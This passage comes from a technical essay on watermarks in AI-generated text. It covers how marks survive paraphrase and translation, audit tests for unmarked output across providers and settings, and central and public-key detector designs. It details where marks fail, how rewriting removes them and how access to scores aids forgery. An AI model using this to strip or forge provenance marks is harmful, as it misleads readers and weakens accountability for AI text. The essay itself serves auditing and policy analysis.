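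They also had a model translate the marked texts into French and back into English, adding its own mark as it translated. The French text contains none of the English word runs that made up the old mark, so little should remain to interfere with a new one. Yet weak new marks appeared in only 4–14% of the texts, even less often than in paraphrases. The main obstacle seems to be that a translator has few ways to render a given sentence. In 13 of the 16 combinations of schemes and strengths, strengthening the old mark changed the result by less than six percentage points.

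Some interference remains. The two largest drops, of 12 and 19 points, both occurred when the new mark used a fixed list. This is plausibly because a fixed list favours the same words everywhere, so a chance mismatch between two providers' patterns affects every text in the same direction. Suppose a 128-token rewrite keeps 100 words that A's mark favoured, and only 40 of them are on B's list, when we would expect 50 by chance. B then starts 10 green tokens short, which lowers its z-score by 1.8. When the list changes at every step, as it does with a window, such mismatches even out over the text.

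The suggested test for an unknown watermark would flag a great many human texts. Weak watermarking often fails to mark a legal notice or a recipe because there are few other ways to word it.

### Marks that leave the probabilities alone

The schemes that large providers now use, unlike the three in the experiment, don't favour any tokens on average over all keys. Luo and colleagues considered two such schemes but left both out, one because its inventors had said it doesn't survive paraphrasing, and the other because it might not have worked with the different keys that the experiment needed.

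For these schemes, if B's mark preserves the probability of every complete text, averaged over B's keys, it should not weaken A's mark any more than unmarked rewriting would. B's keyed sampler then produces each possible rewrite exactly as often as an ordinary sampler would. The result of A's detector depends only on A's key and the words of the rewrite, so it will find the old mark equally often in both cases.

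The same reasoning applies to the new mark. Averaged over A's keys, texts with this type of mark are the same mix that A's model would write without marking. B's model therefore receives the same mix of sources and has the same freedom in rewriting them, so B's detector finds the new mark as often as it would if A's texts were unmarked. If B's mark is faint in a paraphrase of A's text, the source probably left B's model too little choice in how to rewrite it.

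The argument rests on two conditions. First, the keys must be independent. If A's model rewrites A's own marked text with the same key, a window that recurs in the rewrite gives the sampler the same random numbers as before, so the sampler tends to repeat its earlier choice. Any surviving evidence of the old mark and any evidence of the new one count towards the same score, so the marks reinforce each other.

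The second condition is that the scheme preserves the probabilities of whole texts, not just of single tokens. A scheme can preserve single-token probabilities but not whole-text ones if it reuses the same random numbers whenever a window recurs. Windows recur often in long answers. In models' reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, Sander and colleagues found that 16% of positions repeated an earlier window for everyday questions, and 34% for programming problems. SynthID-Text and TextSeal2 both have rules for repeated windows. Without such rules, some interference is possible, though it should be small in a rewrite of a page or two.

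A provider may also use one key for a long time, so its results may differ slightly from an average over many keys. A particular pair of keys can, by chance, help or hurt detection in a particular text. With windows of three or four tokens, each text uses so many different random numbers that these chance effects should cancel out over a few hundred texts.

Marks do compete when one sampler applies them at the same time. TextSeal2 can merge two keys into one pattern, so the provider can publish one and keep the other secret. Sander and colleagues prove that no scheme of this type can get more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes, and the two keys have to share that entropy. A detector with both keys loses nothing from the merger. A detector with only the public key found 67% of 200-token answers and 27% of 100-token ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each key alone becomes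 weaker in proportion to the square root of the number of keys. The two marks in a rewrite don't share entropy in this way, because A's sampler used the entropy of A's model when it wrote the text, and B's sampler uses the entropy of B's model when it rewrites it.

### A test that separates the effects

An auditor can easily check the prediction for deployed marks with three groups of rewrites. In all three, A's model writes the source text and B's model paraphrases it under the same instructions.

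| Source | B's mark | What A's detector measures | What B's detector measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by A | Off | How much of the old mark survives the rewriting | False positives |
| Marked by A | On | Whether the new mark does further damage | How often the new mark takes |
| Not marked | On | False positives | How often the new mark takes without an old one |

Comparing the first two rows shows how the new mark affects the old one, and comparing the last two shows the reverse. *Lost in Overlap* has a counterpart for the first comparison but reports none for the second, so its claim about new marks is hard to judge. The auditor should also run A's detector on the marked sources before the rewriting, so that a mark that was never detectable isn't counted as lost.

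The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. To measure it to within five percentage points, with rates near 50%, takes about

n = 2 × 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 770

texts in each group. A margin of ten points needs only about 190. Using the same marked sources in the first two groups will reduce the number somewhat, because differences between texts then affect both groups alike.

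The auditor should choose instructions that leave some of the old mark intact, such as a light edit of a long text. After a full paraphrase, A's detector will find almost nothing in either of the first two groups, and comparing two rates near zero wouldn't show whether the marks interfere. The auditor should also report how often both detectors find a mark in the same text, because that result is the most likely to confuse a reader. It would usually mean that B's model changed enough words to leave its own mark but copied enough of A's phrases to preserve the old one.

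This test requires a way to turn off each provider's mark. OpenAI's API allows that, so OpenAI's model can take either role. Nemecek and colleagues report that Claude's users can't turn its mark off, so Anthropic would have to cooperate or run part of the test itself.

### Marks tied to meaning

Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the meaning, so several researchers have tried to tie the mark to the meaning. The sampler still favours some tokens over others, but which ones depends on the meaning of the preceding text rather than its exact last few tokens. Rewording that text then doesn't change which tokens are favoured, as long as its meaning stays the same.

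A perfect scheme of this kind would have no window to break, so the share of the signal left in the survival formula would rise from (1 − q)^(h+1) to 1 − q. With a quarter of the tokens replaced, 75% of the signal would survive, compared with 42% for a two-token window. For a mark that starts out as strong as textGrain's in the 400-token test, the detection rate would be about 68% instead of 23%. For the bridge paraphrase, 53% of the signal would survive instead of about 4%. The gain is large, but the mark would still depend on which words the text contains, so each replaced word would remove its share of the evidence unless the scheme also treated synonyms alike.

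Real schemes fall well short of this. The meaning-based scheme in Luo and colleagues' experiment did no better than green lists. In the weak setting, its detection rate fell from 88% to 59% after an unmarked paraphrase, while that of green lists fell from 99.9% to 72%. After translation into French and back, the detector found the meaning-based mark in 6% of texts and the green-list mark in 45%. In the strong setting, those rates were 3% and 69%. A meaning-based mark should survive translation well, so these figures may reflect a problem with the implementation or its settings. Even so, they are a reason not to accept a claim of robustness without a test on the rewriting task in question.

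The same scheme was unusually strong as a new mark. Even in its weak setting, it appeared in 80–90% of paraphrases and cut the detection rate of an old green-list mark to 3%. But it raised the perplexity of those paraphrases from 7.0 to 12.3, so its weak setting isn't comparable to the weak setting for green lists.

SynGuard, a 2025 method, adds a meaning-based component to SynthID-Text. Its developers report better detection after paraphrasing and back-translation than with SynthID-Text alone. A provider that adopted such a hybrid would have to check whether it still leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the added component favours certain words in a given context, the argument that two marks don't interfere no longer applies, and the provider would also have to retest the quality of its text.

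A further drawback of a mark that survives more rewriting is that it also survives changes to what the text claims. Suppose A's model writes that the council will close the old bridge, and someone edits this to say that the council will keep it open. A fragile mark loses some signal around the changed words, but a more durable one may stay as strong as before, and a reader who finds it could blame A's model for the false report. This is another reason not to use marks to hold a particular provider responsible for a text.

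*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, no mark can survive every rewrite that preserves a text's quality.

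## Checking a provider's service for output that goes unmarked

If provider B's model thoroughly paraphrases the bridge paragraph, B's new mark will probably be the only evidence that a model was involved. But B may mark text from its chatbot and not from the API it sells to developers. Users can also reach the same model through a cloud company or another firm's product, and each route may have its own default for marking.

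Finding such gaps takes far fewer texts than measuring a detection rate. For each route, the auditor asks the model for three passages of free prose, each about 1,000 tokens long. Suppose the detector finds a mark in 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%. By the square-root rule, the same mark would have a typical z-score of about 7 at 1,000 tokens, well above the 2.3 needed to flag a text. If marking is off, the detector will flag all three passages only about once in a million tries. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models, each available from at most four providers (Anthropic and three cloud companies), so 228 texts would cover all 76 possible combinations.

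### Coverage in early December 2026

| Provider | Own apps | API | Cloud hosting | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On | On | On at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Worldwide |
| Google | On in the Gemini app | On, according to staff | Not confirmed for Vertex AI | Not specified |
| OpenAI | On for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text | Off unless the customer turns it on | Announced in October | Apps in the EU only, API worldwide |
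| Mistral | On in Vibe | Off unless the customer turns it on | Private cloud in progress | Not specified |

Anthropic has the broadest coverage. It began with models launched on or after 2 August and has since added older ones, back to Opus 3. At least 18 of the 19 models also mark their output on the partner clouds. Anthropic warns that some platforms or features may not support every type of mark, but doesn't name them. It also makes an exception for six older models at unusual sampling settings.

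Google's coverage is harder to establish. Its public overview mentions text marking only for the Gemini app and web experience. The best evidence on the API is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer of a small European game asked because the AI Act requires a mark on the game's text. A Google employee first replied that API text had no mark and that Google didn't plan to add one. After checking with colleagues, the employee corrected this in August, saying that API text does carry a SynthID mark, as does text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two Google developer tools.

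Other developers asked when marking had begun and whether it covered Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Google later replied without directly answering either question. It said that it doesn't publish activation dates for individual models and that forum replies are not legal advice. Google has no public detector for this text, so developers can't check for themselves. Text from the Gemini API probably carries a mark, but an auditor should ask Google for a written list of the models and services that mark their text.

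The thread also shows why one check isn't enough. Google announced that from 1 December it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so a customer's model could change without any change to their code. Auditors should record the date and exact model for each test and repeat the test after such a switch.

OpenAI's rollout depends on where the user is. On 5 October it said that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text would carry the mark for EU users on all plans within weeks. As Rijo notes, OpenAI's documents don't explain what makes output eligible or which models offer marking through the API. A month later, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's guide to text marks, still described OpenAI's position as "EU-first, rolling out". The AI Act's transition period for older systems ended on 2 December, so the EU rollout should now be complete, but only a test can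 confirm it. The auditor should send the same requests from accounts inside and outside the EU, because a reader in Paris may well receive an unmarked paraphrase that ChatGPT wrote for someone in New York.

Mistral's mark went into service on 2 December. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant, and covers both Mistral's models and other companies' models hosted there, so a mark from Vibe identifies the service but not necessarily the model's developer. API customers have to request marking on every call, and forgetting to do so in one place can leave part of a product unmarked. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines must supply and keep their own keys, and a detector without those keys won't find their marks.

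Meta has published its text-marking method, TextSeal, but may not be using it in a product. Sander and colleagues say Meta "released" TextSeal, but describe the marks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as deployed. In August, InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* mentioned only image marks and signed file records for Meta's consumer services. Timewell names Grok, xAI's chatbot, as another service that was slow to mark text.

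Products that resell access to several models need to be checked separately. Segmind, one such platform, advises customers to find out whether each model adds a watermark, a signed record, both or neither. It describes provenance at its own gateway as a future priority. Users of a paraphrasing app may not know which provider's model it uses. An app built on OpenAI's or Mistral's API returns unmarked text unless its developer has turned marking on.

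### Sampling settings that remove the choice

API customers can often change two sampler settings besides the temperature. Top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

All three can weaken a mark by leaving the sampler less choice. The table shows how some settings affect the earlier weather example. In one round of SynthID-Text's tournament, the evidence per token is proportional to the chance that two draws give different words. The last column shows how much longer a text would have to be to reach the same z-score if every token offered this choice.

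| Setting | Grey | Overcast | Windy | Wet | Chance that two draws differ | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1× |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 1.3× |
| top_k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 2× |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 4.1× |
| Temperature 0 or top_k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No length is enough |

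Moderate changes to the temperature weaken the watermark only a little, but a temperature of zero removes it. Customers often choose that setting for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the same answer every time.

Anthropic's exception covers Haiku 4.5, Opus 3, and versions 4.5 and 4.6 of both Opus and Sonnet. Their text may not reliably carry the mark when temperature, top_p or top_k has any non-default value. Anthropic doesn't say why. Lack of choice can't fully explain it, because a higher temperature gives the sampler more choice and should strengthen the mark. Perhaps the marking software for these models works fully only with the default settings. Anthropic also doesn't say why the newer models need no such warning. Customers may be unable to change the settings on those models, which an auditor can check with one request.

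### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, can also weaken a mark. In the basic version, if the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the large model accepts it with probability

min(1, p/q).

When the algorithm first rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement. It gives each possible token a probability proportional to p − q where that is positive, and zero otherwise, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's. The resulting text follows exactly the large model's probabilities.

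Suppose the small model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.2, and "windy" and "wet" 0.1 each, while the large model gives them its usual 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The large model accepts a drafted "grey" two thirds of the time and always accepts the other words. If it rejects "grey", it replaces it with "overcast" or "windy", with equal probability. "Grey" then appears 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the time, which matches the large model's own probability for it.

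The replacement is harder to mark than the draft. If "grey" won the keyed draw, the other words' keyed numbers are likely to be poor, and using them again to choose the replacement would distort the probabilities. A new random draw would avoid this but leave the replacement unmarked. In tests by Sander and colleagues, each round of drafting and checking produced 2.74 tokens on average. The last token of each round came from this final step, so more than a third of the text was hard to mark.

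The first version of TextSeal used one key for drafted tokens and another for replacements. This doesn't slow the model down, but the evidence is weaker because the detector can't identify which key produced a given token. OpenAI's method for textGrain checks the draft against the probabilities after the key has changed them. This preserves more of the mark, but in the same tests each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

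TextSeal2 uses the same keys for the replacement without distorting the probabilities. It treats the keyed draw as a race. Each word has to cover a distance of −ln(R), where R is its keyed number, at a speed equal to its probability. The first to finish becomes the drafted token. Here is a simplified example with one key, in which the large model rejects "grey":

| Candidate | Keyed distance | Speed in the draft | Finishing time | Distance left when grey wins | Speed in the second race | Finishing time |
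|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| overcast | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| windy | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.85 | 0 | – |

"Windy" wins the second race and replaces "grey". The method works because the distances follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. If buses come completely at random, someone who has already waited ten minutes can expect the same remaining wait as someone who has just arrived. Likewise, the distances left over after the first race are as random as new ones, so the second race gives each replacement its correct probability. But the leftover distances still come from the key. "Windy" started with a short keyed distance, and the detector scores it about 2.0, compared with an average of 1 for unmarked tokens.

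The full method runs a single second race over all the positions in the draft to determine both where to cut the draft off and which token to put there. Sander and colleagues also tested an otherwise equivalent scheme with a separate key for the last token of each round. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the watermark was detectable in 60% of that scheme's 200-token answers, compared with 89% for TextSeal2. Both ran at the same speed.

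Mistral's scheme also supports speculative decoding, and Mistral compared it with other schemes both with and without speculative decoding. Mistral and the software company Red Hat have added marking to vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run models. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes how the program uses a key and the last four tokens to make a Gumbel-max draw, and how this works with speculative decoding. The program's ordinary sampler already used the Gumbel-max calculation with fresh random numbers, so adding marking mainly meant replacing those numbers with keyed ones.

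Users can't see whether a service is using speculative decoding. A provider might use it only in a fast mode or at busy times, so the auditor should ask the provider when it's used and repeat the test under those conditions.

### Short and copied text

A short answer can look unmarked even when marking is on. By the square-root rule, textGrain's detection rate of 80% at 200 tokens would drop to about 46% at 100 tokens and 23% at 50. A product that rewrites one sentence at a time may therefore never produce a text long enough to test, even if it marks every sentence. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets a threshold of 200 tokens.

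An auditor can get around this by joining many short outputs. Sixteen 50-token answers make an 800-token text, which, if marked, typically has a z-score of about 6, even after a small loss where the answers meet. If the detector still finds nothing, marking is probably off. This works less well for Mistral, because its sampler draws a new hidden set of keys for each request. Joining answers also doesn't help a reader who has only one of them.

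Extra length doesn't help with copied text, because the sampler has no real choice of words. Mistral exempts its transcription and image-to-text models from watermarking, which reproduce existing words. Structured output, such as the data format JSON, also fixes much of the text in advance, because the brackets and field names have to be right. One developer asked Google whether this affected Gemini's mark and got no direct answer.

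To test copying, the auditor can ask the model to repeat a long human-written text word for word. The detector should find no watermark in the copy. If it flags the copy, the auditor should compare it with the original, because the model may have changed some words.

### Who can close each gap

| Gap | Who can close it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| API marking off by default | The provider, or each customer for its own product | Little computing, and possibly some lost customers for the provider |
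| ChatGPT text outside the EU | OpenAI | Little computing, but OpenAI gives up its limited trial |
| Unclear coverage of models or clouds | The provider and its cloud partners | Engineering where marking is missing, and a public list |
| Temperature at or near zero | The provider, by refusing such settings | Customers can no longer ask for the most probable answer |
| Weak marks under speculative decoding | The provider | Development work or slightly slower output |
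| Model run on the customer's own machines | The customer, with software such as vLLM | Setting up the software, storing the keys and running a detector |
| Short answers | Nobody, for one answer alone | More text, or a signed record outside the text |
| Copied text | Nobody, without changing the user's words | The copy would no longer be exact |

Sander and colleagues timed their sampler and found that marking adds almost no computing time, and InfoQ reports that Claude's mark adds no delay and no charge. Removing a customer's choice of settings is harder to justify. Some customers set the temperature to zero only to get the same answer each time. A provider could offer them a keyed draw with a fixed key, which is also repeatable. Other customers need the most probable token at each step.

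### Default-on or customer choice

Marking by default makes sense because users lose little. Aaronson argues that a model could have given a vast number of about equally good answers, so using a key to choose among them changes nothing an ordinary user would notice. Tests support this. Rialland and colleagues tested an open Qwen model with and without a mark on its output, and its scores in mathematics, programming and following instructions differed by at most two percentage points. The marked model did better on one test and worse on two, all within the margin of error. According to 樊, OpenAI found no meaningful loss on its benchmarks for Astra, its flagship model.

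Marking by default also helps small developers who know little about marking. The developers on Google's forum, including one who provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, wanted to rely on Google's mark instead of building their own. The European Commission's guidelines allow this. If a provider leaves marking off, such developers have to learn that the setting exists and remember to turn it on in every part of their product.

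OpenAI and Mistral have reasons for leaving the decision to API customers. OpenAI says this lets customers decide how marking fits their own legal obligations. Mistral expects some customers to mark the finished text with their own system or another company's. A customer may also use a model to sort emails or fill in a database, where nobody will read the output as prose. A customer that lawfully trains a small model on the output may not want the provider's mark to leave a trace in that model.

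Mistral's reason is weaker than it sounds. A customer can attach a signed record to a file whether or not the text has a mark. Adding a text mark to finished text requires having it rewritten, and with schemes that preserve the model's probabilities, Mistral's mark should not interfere with the new one. The customer may actually object to having its product identified as Mistral's.

These are reasons to let customers choose whether their text is marked, but not reasons to leave marking off by default. An API could mark text unless the customer turns marking off. The restaurant assistant's output would then be marked without any work by its developer, and the company sorting emails could still opt out.

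Another reason OpenAI is starting small is that it wants "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". That is reasonable for a technology that has known error rates and whose mistakes can lead to false accusations, but it supports a limited trial better than a permanent default.

If developers can turn marking off, neither default would stop one who wants to sell unmarked paraphrases. Once the developer turns it off, any user of the app can paste in the bridge paragraph and get back a version without B's mark. Anthropic avoids this by not letting API customers turn marking off, so the company sorting emails gets marked text too.

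## Detecting the marks of many providers

Suppose an editor receives the bridge paragraph after provider B's model has reworded it. The text carries B's mark and almost none of A's, but the editor doesn't know that B's model, or any model, was involved. To find out, the editor has to check for the mark of every provider whose model might have produced the text.

In December 2026 the editor can't do that, because each provider has its own key, the schemes differ, and only approved groups can use the detectors. Anthropic offers its text detector as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. It plans to widen access. OpenAI also limits its detector to approved organisations, such as AI research and academic institutions. According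 to Rijo, OpenAI is keeping the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

A newspaper therefore qualifies for one of these detectors but may not qualify for the other, and an ordinary reader can use neither. Public detection is more advanced for images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks pictures and audio for OpenAI's marks, which use Google's SynthID. Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle…* (2026) that Aaronson was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools for text.

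### Four ways to check for every mark

Providers could all use one key. They could also keep separate keys and let one central verifier or several pass texts to the providers' detectors. Or they could use marks that anyone can check with a public key.

| Design | Who can forge a mark | Who sees the submitted text | What happens if a key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all | Every provider, and anyone else who holds the key | Only the key holder who runs the check | Outsiders can forge the common mark, and all providers must change keys |
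| Separate keys, central verifier | Each provider, for its own mark | The verifier and every provider | Outsiders can forge one provider's mark |
| Separate keys, several verifiers | Each provider, for its own mark | The chosen verifier and the providers it works with | Outsiders can forge one provider's mark |
| Public-key marks | Each provider, for its own mark | Nobody else | Outsiders can forge one provider's mark if its secret signing key leaks |

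A single key shared by all providers would be the most convenient for the editor, because one test would cover every provider. But their samplers would also need to use the same scheme and window, and split text in the same way. If A's model treats "councillors" as one token and B's model treats it as three, the same key gives them different keyed numbers.

The main weakness is that anyone who holds the key can forge the mark, and each new provider adds another place where the key could leak. After a leak, all the providers would have to switch keys together. A detector would still find the old mark in texts already in circulation, but nobody could tell whether it was genuine or forged, except in copies that can be shown to date from before the leak.

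### Central and distributed verifiers

In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central verifier that providers could join voluntarily. A trusted authority would run a public page where anyone can submit a text. If the text comes with a signed record, the verifier checks the signature and shows the user what the record contains. If there is no record, or the signature fails, the verifier sends the text to each provider's detector and collects the results. Each provider keeps its own marking scheme and keys, so a leak at one company doesn't compromise the others' marks.

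With ten providers, this design sends a copy of whatever the user submits to eleven organisations. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record but would rather not show the summary to a company. The paper also points to a conflict of interest if someone takes B to court over a harmful text, because B's own detector would supply the evidence on whether B's model wrote it.

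The authority could avoid both problems by holding copies of the keys and running the detectors itself, but then a single break-in would expose every provider's key. Without holding the keys, it could still guard against dishonest answers by mixing texts of known origin into the requests and checking whether each provider reports them correctly.

At a workshop for the study, some participants thought that a single standard might be too demanding for providers. Puccetti therefore also describes a decentralised version, in which an authority decides which third parties to trust and each third party runs its own verifier with its own standards. For example, a press association might run a verifier for journalists, and a group of universities might run one for teachers.

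The drawback is that a verifier may not cover every provider. If the editor's verifier works only with A and C, it will find no mark in a paraphrase by B, and the editor may conclude that a person wrote it. Every negative result should therefore list the providers whose marks the verifier looked for. Third parties could also run the detectors themselves if providers gave them the software and the keys. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would provide the software, but sharing the keys more widely would make a leak more likely.

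### A signature inside the text

Public-key marks avoid these problems by using digital signatures. A signer has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that can only check them. Since plain text has no room for an attached signature, Fairoze and colleagues hide it in the choice of words.

1. The model writes a short block of text in the ordinary way. In the experiments, a block was 16 or 32 characters long.
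2. Two hash functions, which turn any text into a random-looking number of fixed length, convert this block into the numbers h₁ and h₂. The provider signs h₁ with its secret key.
3. The provider adds error correction, which is extra data that allows a reader to repair a few wrong bits. It then combines the result with h₂ so that the bits look random:

c = h₂ ⊕ Encode(Sign(h₁)),

where ⊕ flips each bit of the encoded signature wherever h₂ has a 1.

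4. The model writes the next block, and a third hash function turns that block into a single bit. If this equals the first bit of c, the block stays. Otherwise the model throws the block away and writes another. It does the same for each remaining bit of c.
5. To check a text, anyone can recompute h₁ and h₂ from the opening block, read the bits of c from the blocks that follow, undo the ⊕, repair any errors and test the signature with the public key. The checker doesn't know where a signature begins, so it tries every possible starting point.

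For example, suppose the next bit should be 1 and the model continues the bridge sentence with " after engineers", which is 16 characters long including spaces. If that block hashes to 0, the model tries again, perhaps with " after officials". If the new block hashes to 1, the model keeps it. About half of all blocks give the right bit, so the model needs two attempts on average.

When the next word is almost certain, as "Rex" is after "Tyrannosaurus", the model may use up its attempts. It then keeps a block with the wrong bit and relies on the error correction.

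Fairoze and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. GPT-4 Turbo graded 250 completions for each setting. The average grades were between 27 and 40 out of 100 for every method, including ordinary generation without a mark, so the signature did not obviously harm the text.

A false positive should never occur in practice, because a human text would have to contain a valid signature by accident. The signature also protects the provider against false blame, since nobody without the secret key can sign new text. (Someone can still copy a signed passage into an article of their own.)

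The signatures are long and fragile. One took up about 1,000 tokens with the shorter blocks and 2,000 with the longer ones, which is too long for the bridge paragraph or most emails. Each block's hash also depends on the blocks before it, so one changed word can spoil all the bits that follow. To be sure of finding a signature, the checker needs an unbroken stretch of original text twice as long as the signature. The method might suit a long report that its publisher wants to authenticate and that readers will receive unchanged, but it doesn't suit text that people go on to edit.

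*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a detector that the public can use without easily working out how to generate the mark. Puccetti finds publicly checkable marks less robust than those with secret keys, and notes that a user would still have to test for each provider's mark separately.

### Resistance to editing and resistance to forging

Puccetti's study concludes that no existing method resists both editing and forging. If someone changes the bridge story to say that the council will keep the bridge open, a mark that survives editing will remain on the false version. The change would destroy a mark that certifies the exact text, but so would an innocent correction. Using both kinds together doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can strip the signed record and then edit the marked text. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) also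 notes that robust marks are open to simple forgeries.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, argue that part of the conflict comes from the definition of forging. Under the usual definition for signatures, any altered text that still passes the check counts as a forgery, so a mark that tolerates edits fails automatically. They propose that a detector should accept a text z exactly when

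Φ(z, y) = 1 for some text y that the provider's model really wrote.

Here Φ is a test of closeness that the designer chooses. A lightly corrected article should pass, and a new article written to imitate the mark should fail. Lin and colleagues prove that such marks are possible when "close" means differing by a limited number of symbol substitutions. Their signature uses special hashes that reveal whether two messages are close.

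The altered bridge story is still close to the original by that test, because "close" and "keep open" differ by only a few symbols. Lin and colleagues accept that no single test of closeness is likely to settle every question of blame. Their detector therefore also recovers the passage the model originally wrote, so the editor could see that A's model wrote that the council would close the bridge.

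Recovery could be especially useful for rewritten text. If B's model edited A's text and a person then edited the result, a verifier could recover B's version with B's key, then use A's key to recover A's version from that. But this would work only if each edit stayed within the permitted number of substitutions, and a paraphrase also adds, removes and rearranges words. Recovery is also only theoretical so far, whereas the marks providers use are statistical patterns with secret keys.

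### What a public detector gives away

Providers usually justify keeping their detectors private by saying that a forger could use one to test each attempt. Milis, Sander and colleagues measured how much this access would help a forger in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026). They tested Gumbel-max and green-list marks, each with one key and with two, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They started the forgeries from 1,000 human-written answers averaging about 220 tokens.

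| What the forger can see | Share of human texts given a false mark |
|---|---|
| No detector | 0–0.4% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 0.1–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 1–79% |

The ranges cover the four marks and two methods of forging. Forgers got very little help from a yes-or-no verdict but a lot from token scores. A p-value for the whole text reveals nearly as much as token scores. A yes-or-no detector helped modestly with removing marks, and rewording without any detector already removed most of them.

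These results support a public detector that returns only a verdict. But a teacher who compares essays needs scores, and the provider would have to run the detector and see the text. The editor needs the key to check a text privately, but anyone with the key can calculate every token's score.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider publishes half of its mark. Meta's TextSeal already switches at random between two keys, so the provider can release one and keep the other secret. On honest text, marked or unmarked, the two keys should give about the same total score. A forger who works with the public key raises only the public score, and the provider looks for the resulting gap,

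T = S_public − S_private.

To judge whether T is too large to be chance, the provider takes the difference between the two scores at each token, flips the sign of each difference at random, and adds them up again. It repeats this R times. If k of the new totals are at least as large as T, the p-value is

(1 + k) / (1 + R).

If the public score is 160 and the private score is 105, the gap is 55. If none of 999 random totals reaches 55, the p-value is 1/1,000, and the provider can report that somebody has probably tampered with the text.

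In the experiments, the strongest forgeries passed the public detector on almost all texts, but the provider's test caught most of them. A reader with only the public key would have believed them, so the provider would have to double-check any serious accusation. The public half of the mark is also weaker than the whole, because each key carries only part of the signal.

### False positives from ten detectors

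Suppose that ten providers each run a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, and a verifier reports a text as marked if any of them finds a mark. If the errors are independent, the share of human texts that the verifier flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

In a batch of 1,000 texts, of which 900 are human and 100 carry one provider's mark, the verifier would wrongly flag about 86 of the human texts. If each detector finds 80% of its own provider's texts, as textGrain's does for 200-token psychology passages, the verifier would correctly flag about 80 of the marked texts. More than half of the flagged texts would be human.

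To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, each detector must use a rate of about 0.1%. That raises the z-score needed to flag a text from 2.33 to 3.09. If a detector caught 80% of marked texts at the old threshold, a normal approximation puts their typical score at 3.17. This is only just above the new threshold, so the detection rate falls to about 53%. In the same batch, the verifier would now wrongly flag about 9 human texts and correctly flag 53 marked ones.

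The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of keys. Its first row holds OpenAI's published rates for textGrain.

| Keys tested | Human texts flagged at 1% per key | Rate per key for a 1% total | Detection rate, 200 tokens | Detection rate, 400 tokens | Length needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 80% | 95% | 200 tokens |
| 3 | 3% | 0.33% | 68% | 90% | 250 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% | 53% | 81% | 310 |
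| 30 | 26% | 0.03% | 41% | 71% | 360 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 29% | 60% | 410 |

This penalty is fairly mild for long texts. Testing a hundred keys instead of one roughly doubles the length of text needed for detection. Better detectors also help, and Mistral already tests its own at 0.1%.

A stricter threshold reduces detection of rewrites more, because their marks are weaker to begin with. If close rewriting halves the evidence, as in the earlier rough calculation, a detector finds 23% of 200-token rewrites at a 1% false-positive rate and about 7% at 0.1%. For 400-token rewrites, the same change lowers detection from 37% to about 14%. A verifier that covers ten providers and keeps false accusations rare will therefore miss most short rewrites of this kind, even when every provider marks them.

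There can easily be more keys than providers. A provider that changes its key after a leak needs the old one to check older texts, and customers who run Mistral's software themselves have their own keys. If ten providers had three keys each, the verifier would have to test 30 keys, as in the table's fourth row. An editor who already suspects one provider should test only for that provider's mark, and should make that choice before seeing any results.

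Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of human texts will flag at most 1% between them, because the total can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. This holds even if their errors are not independent, which they may not be, since a text with many repeated phrases could mislead several detectors at once. But it assumes that each detector has the rate its provider states, and confirming a rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of human texts in every language.

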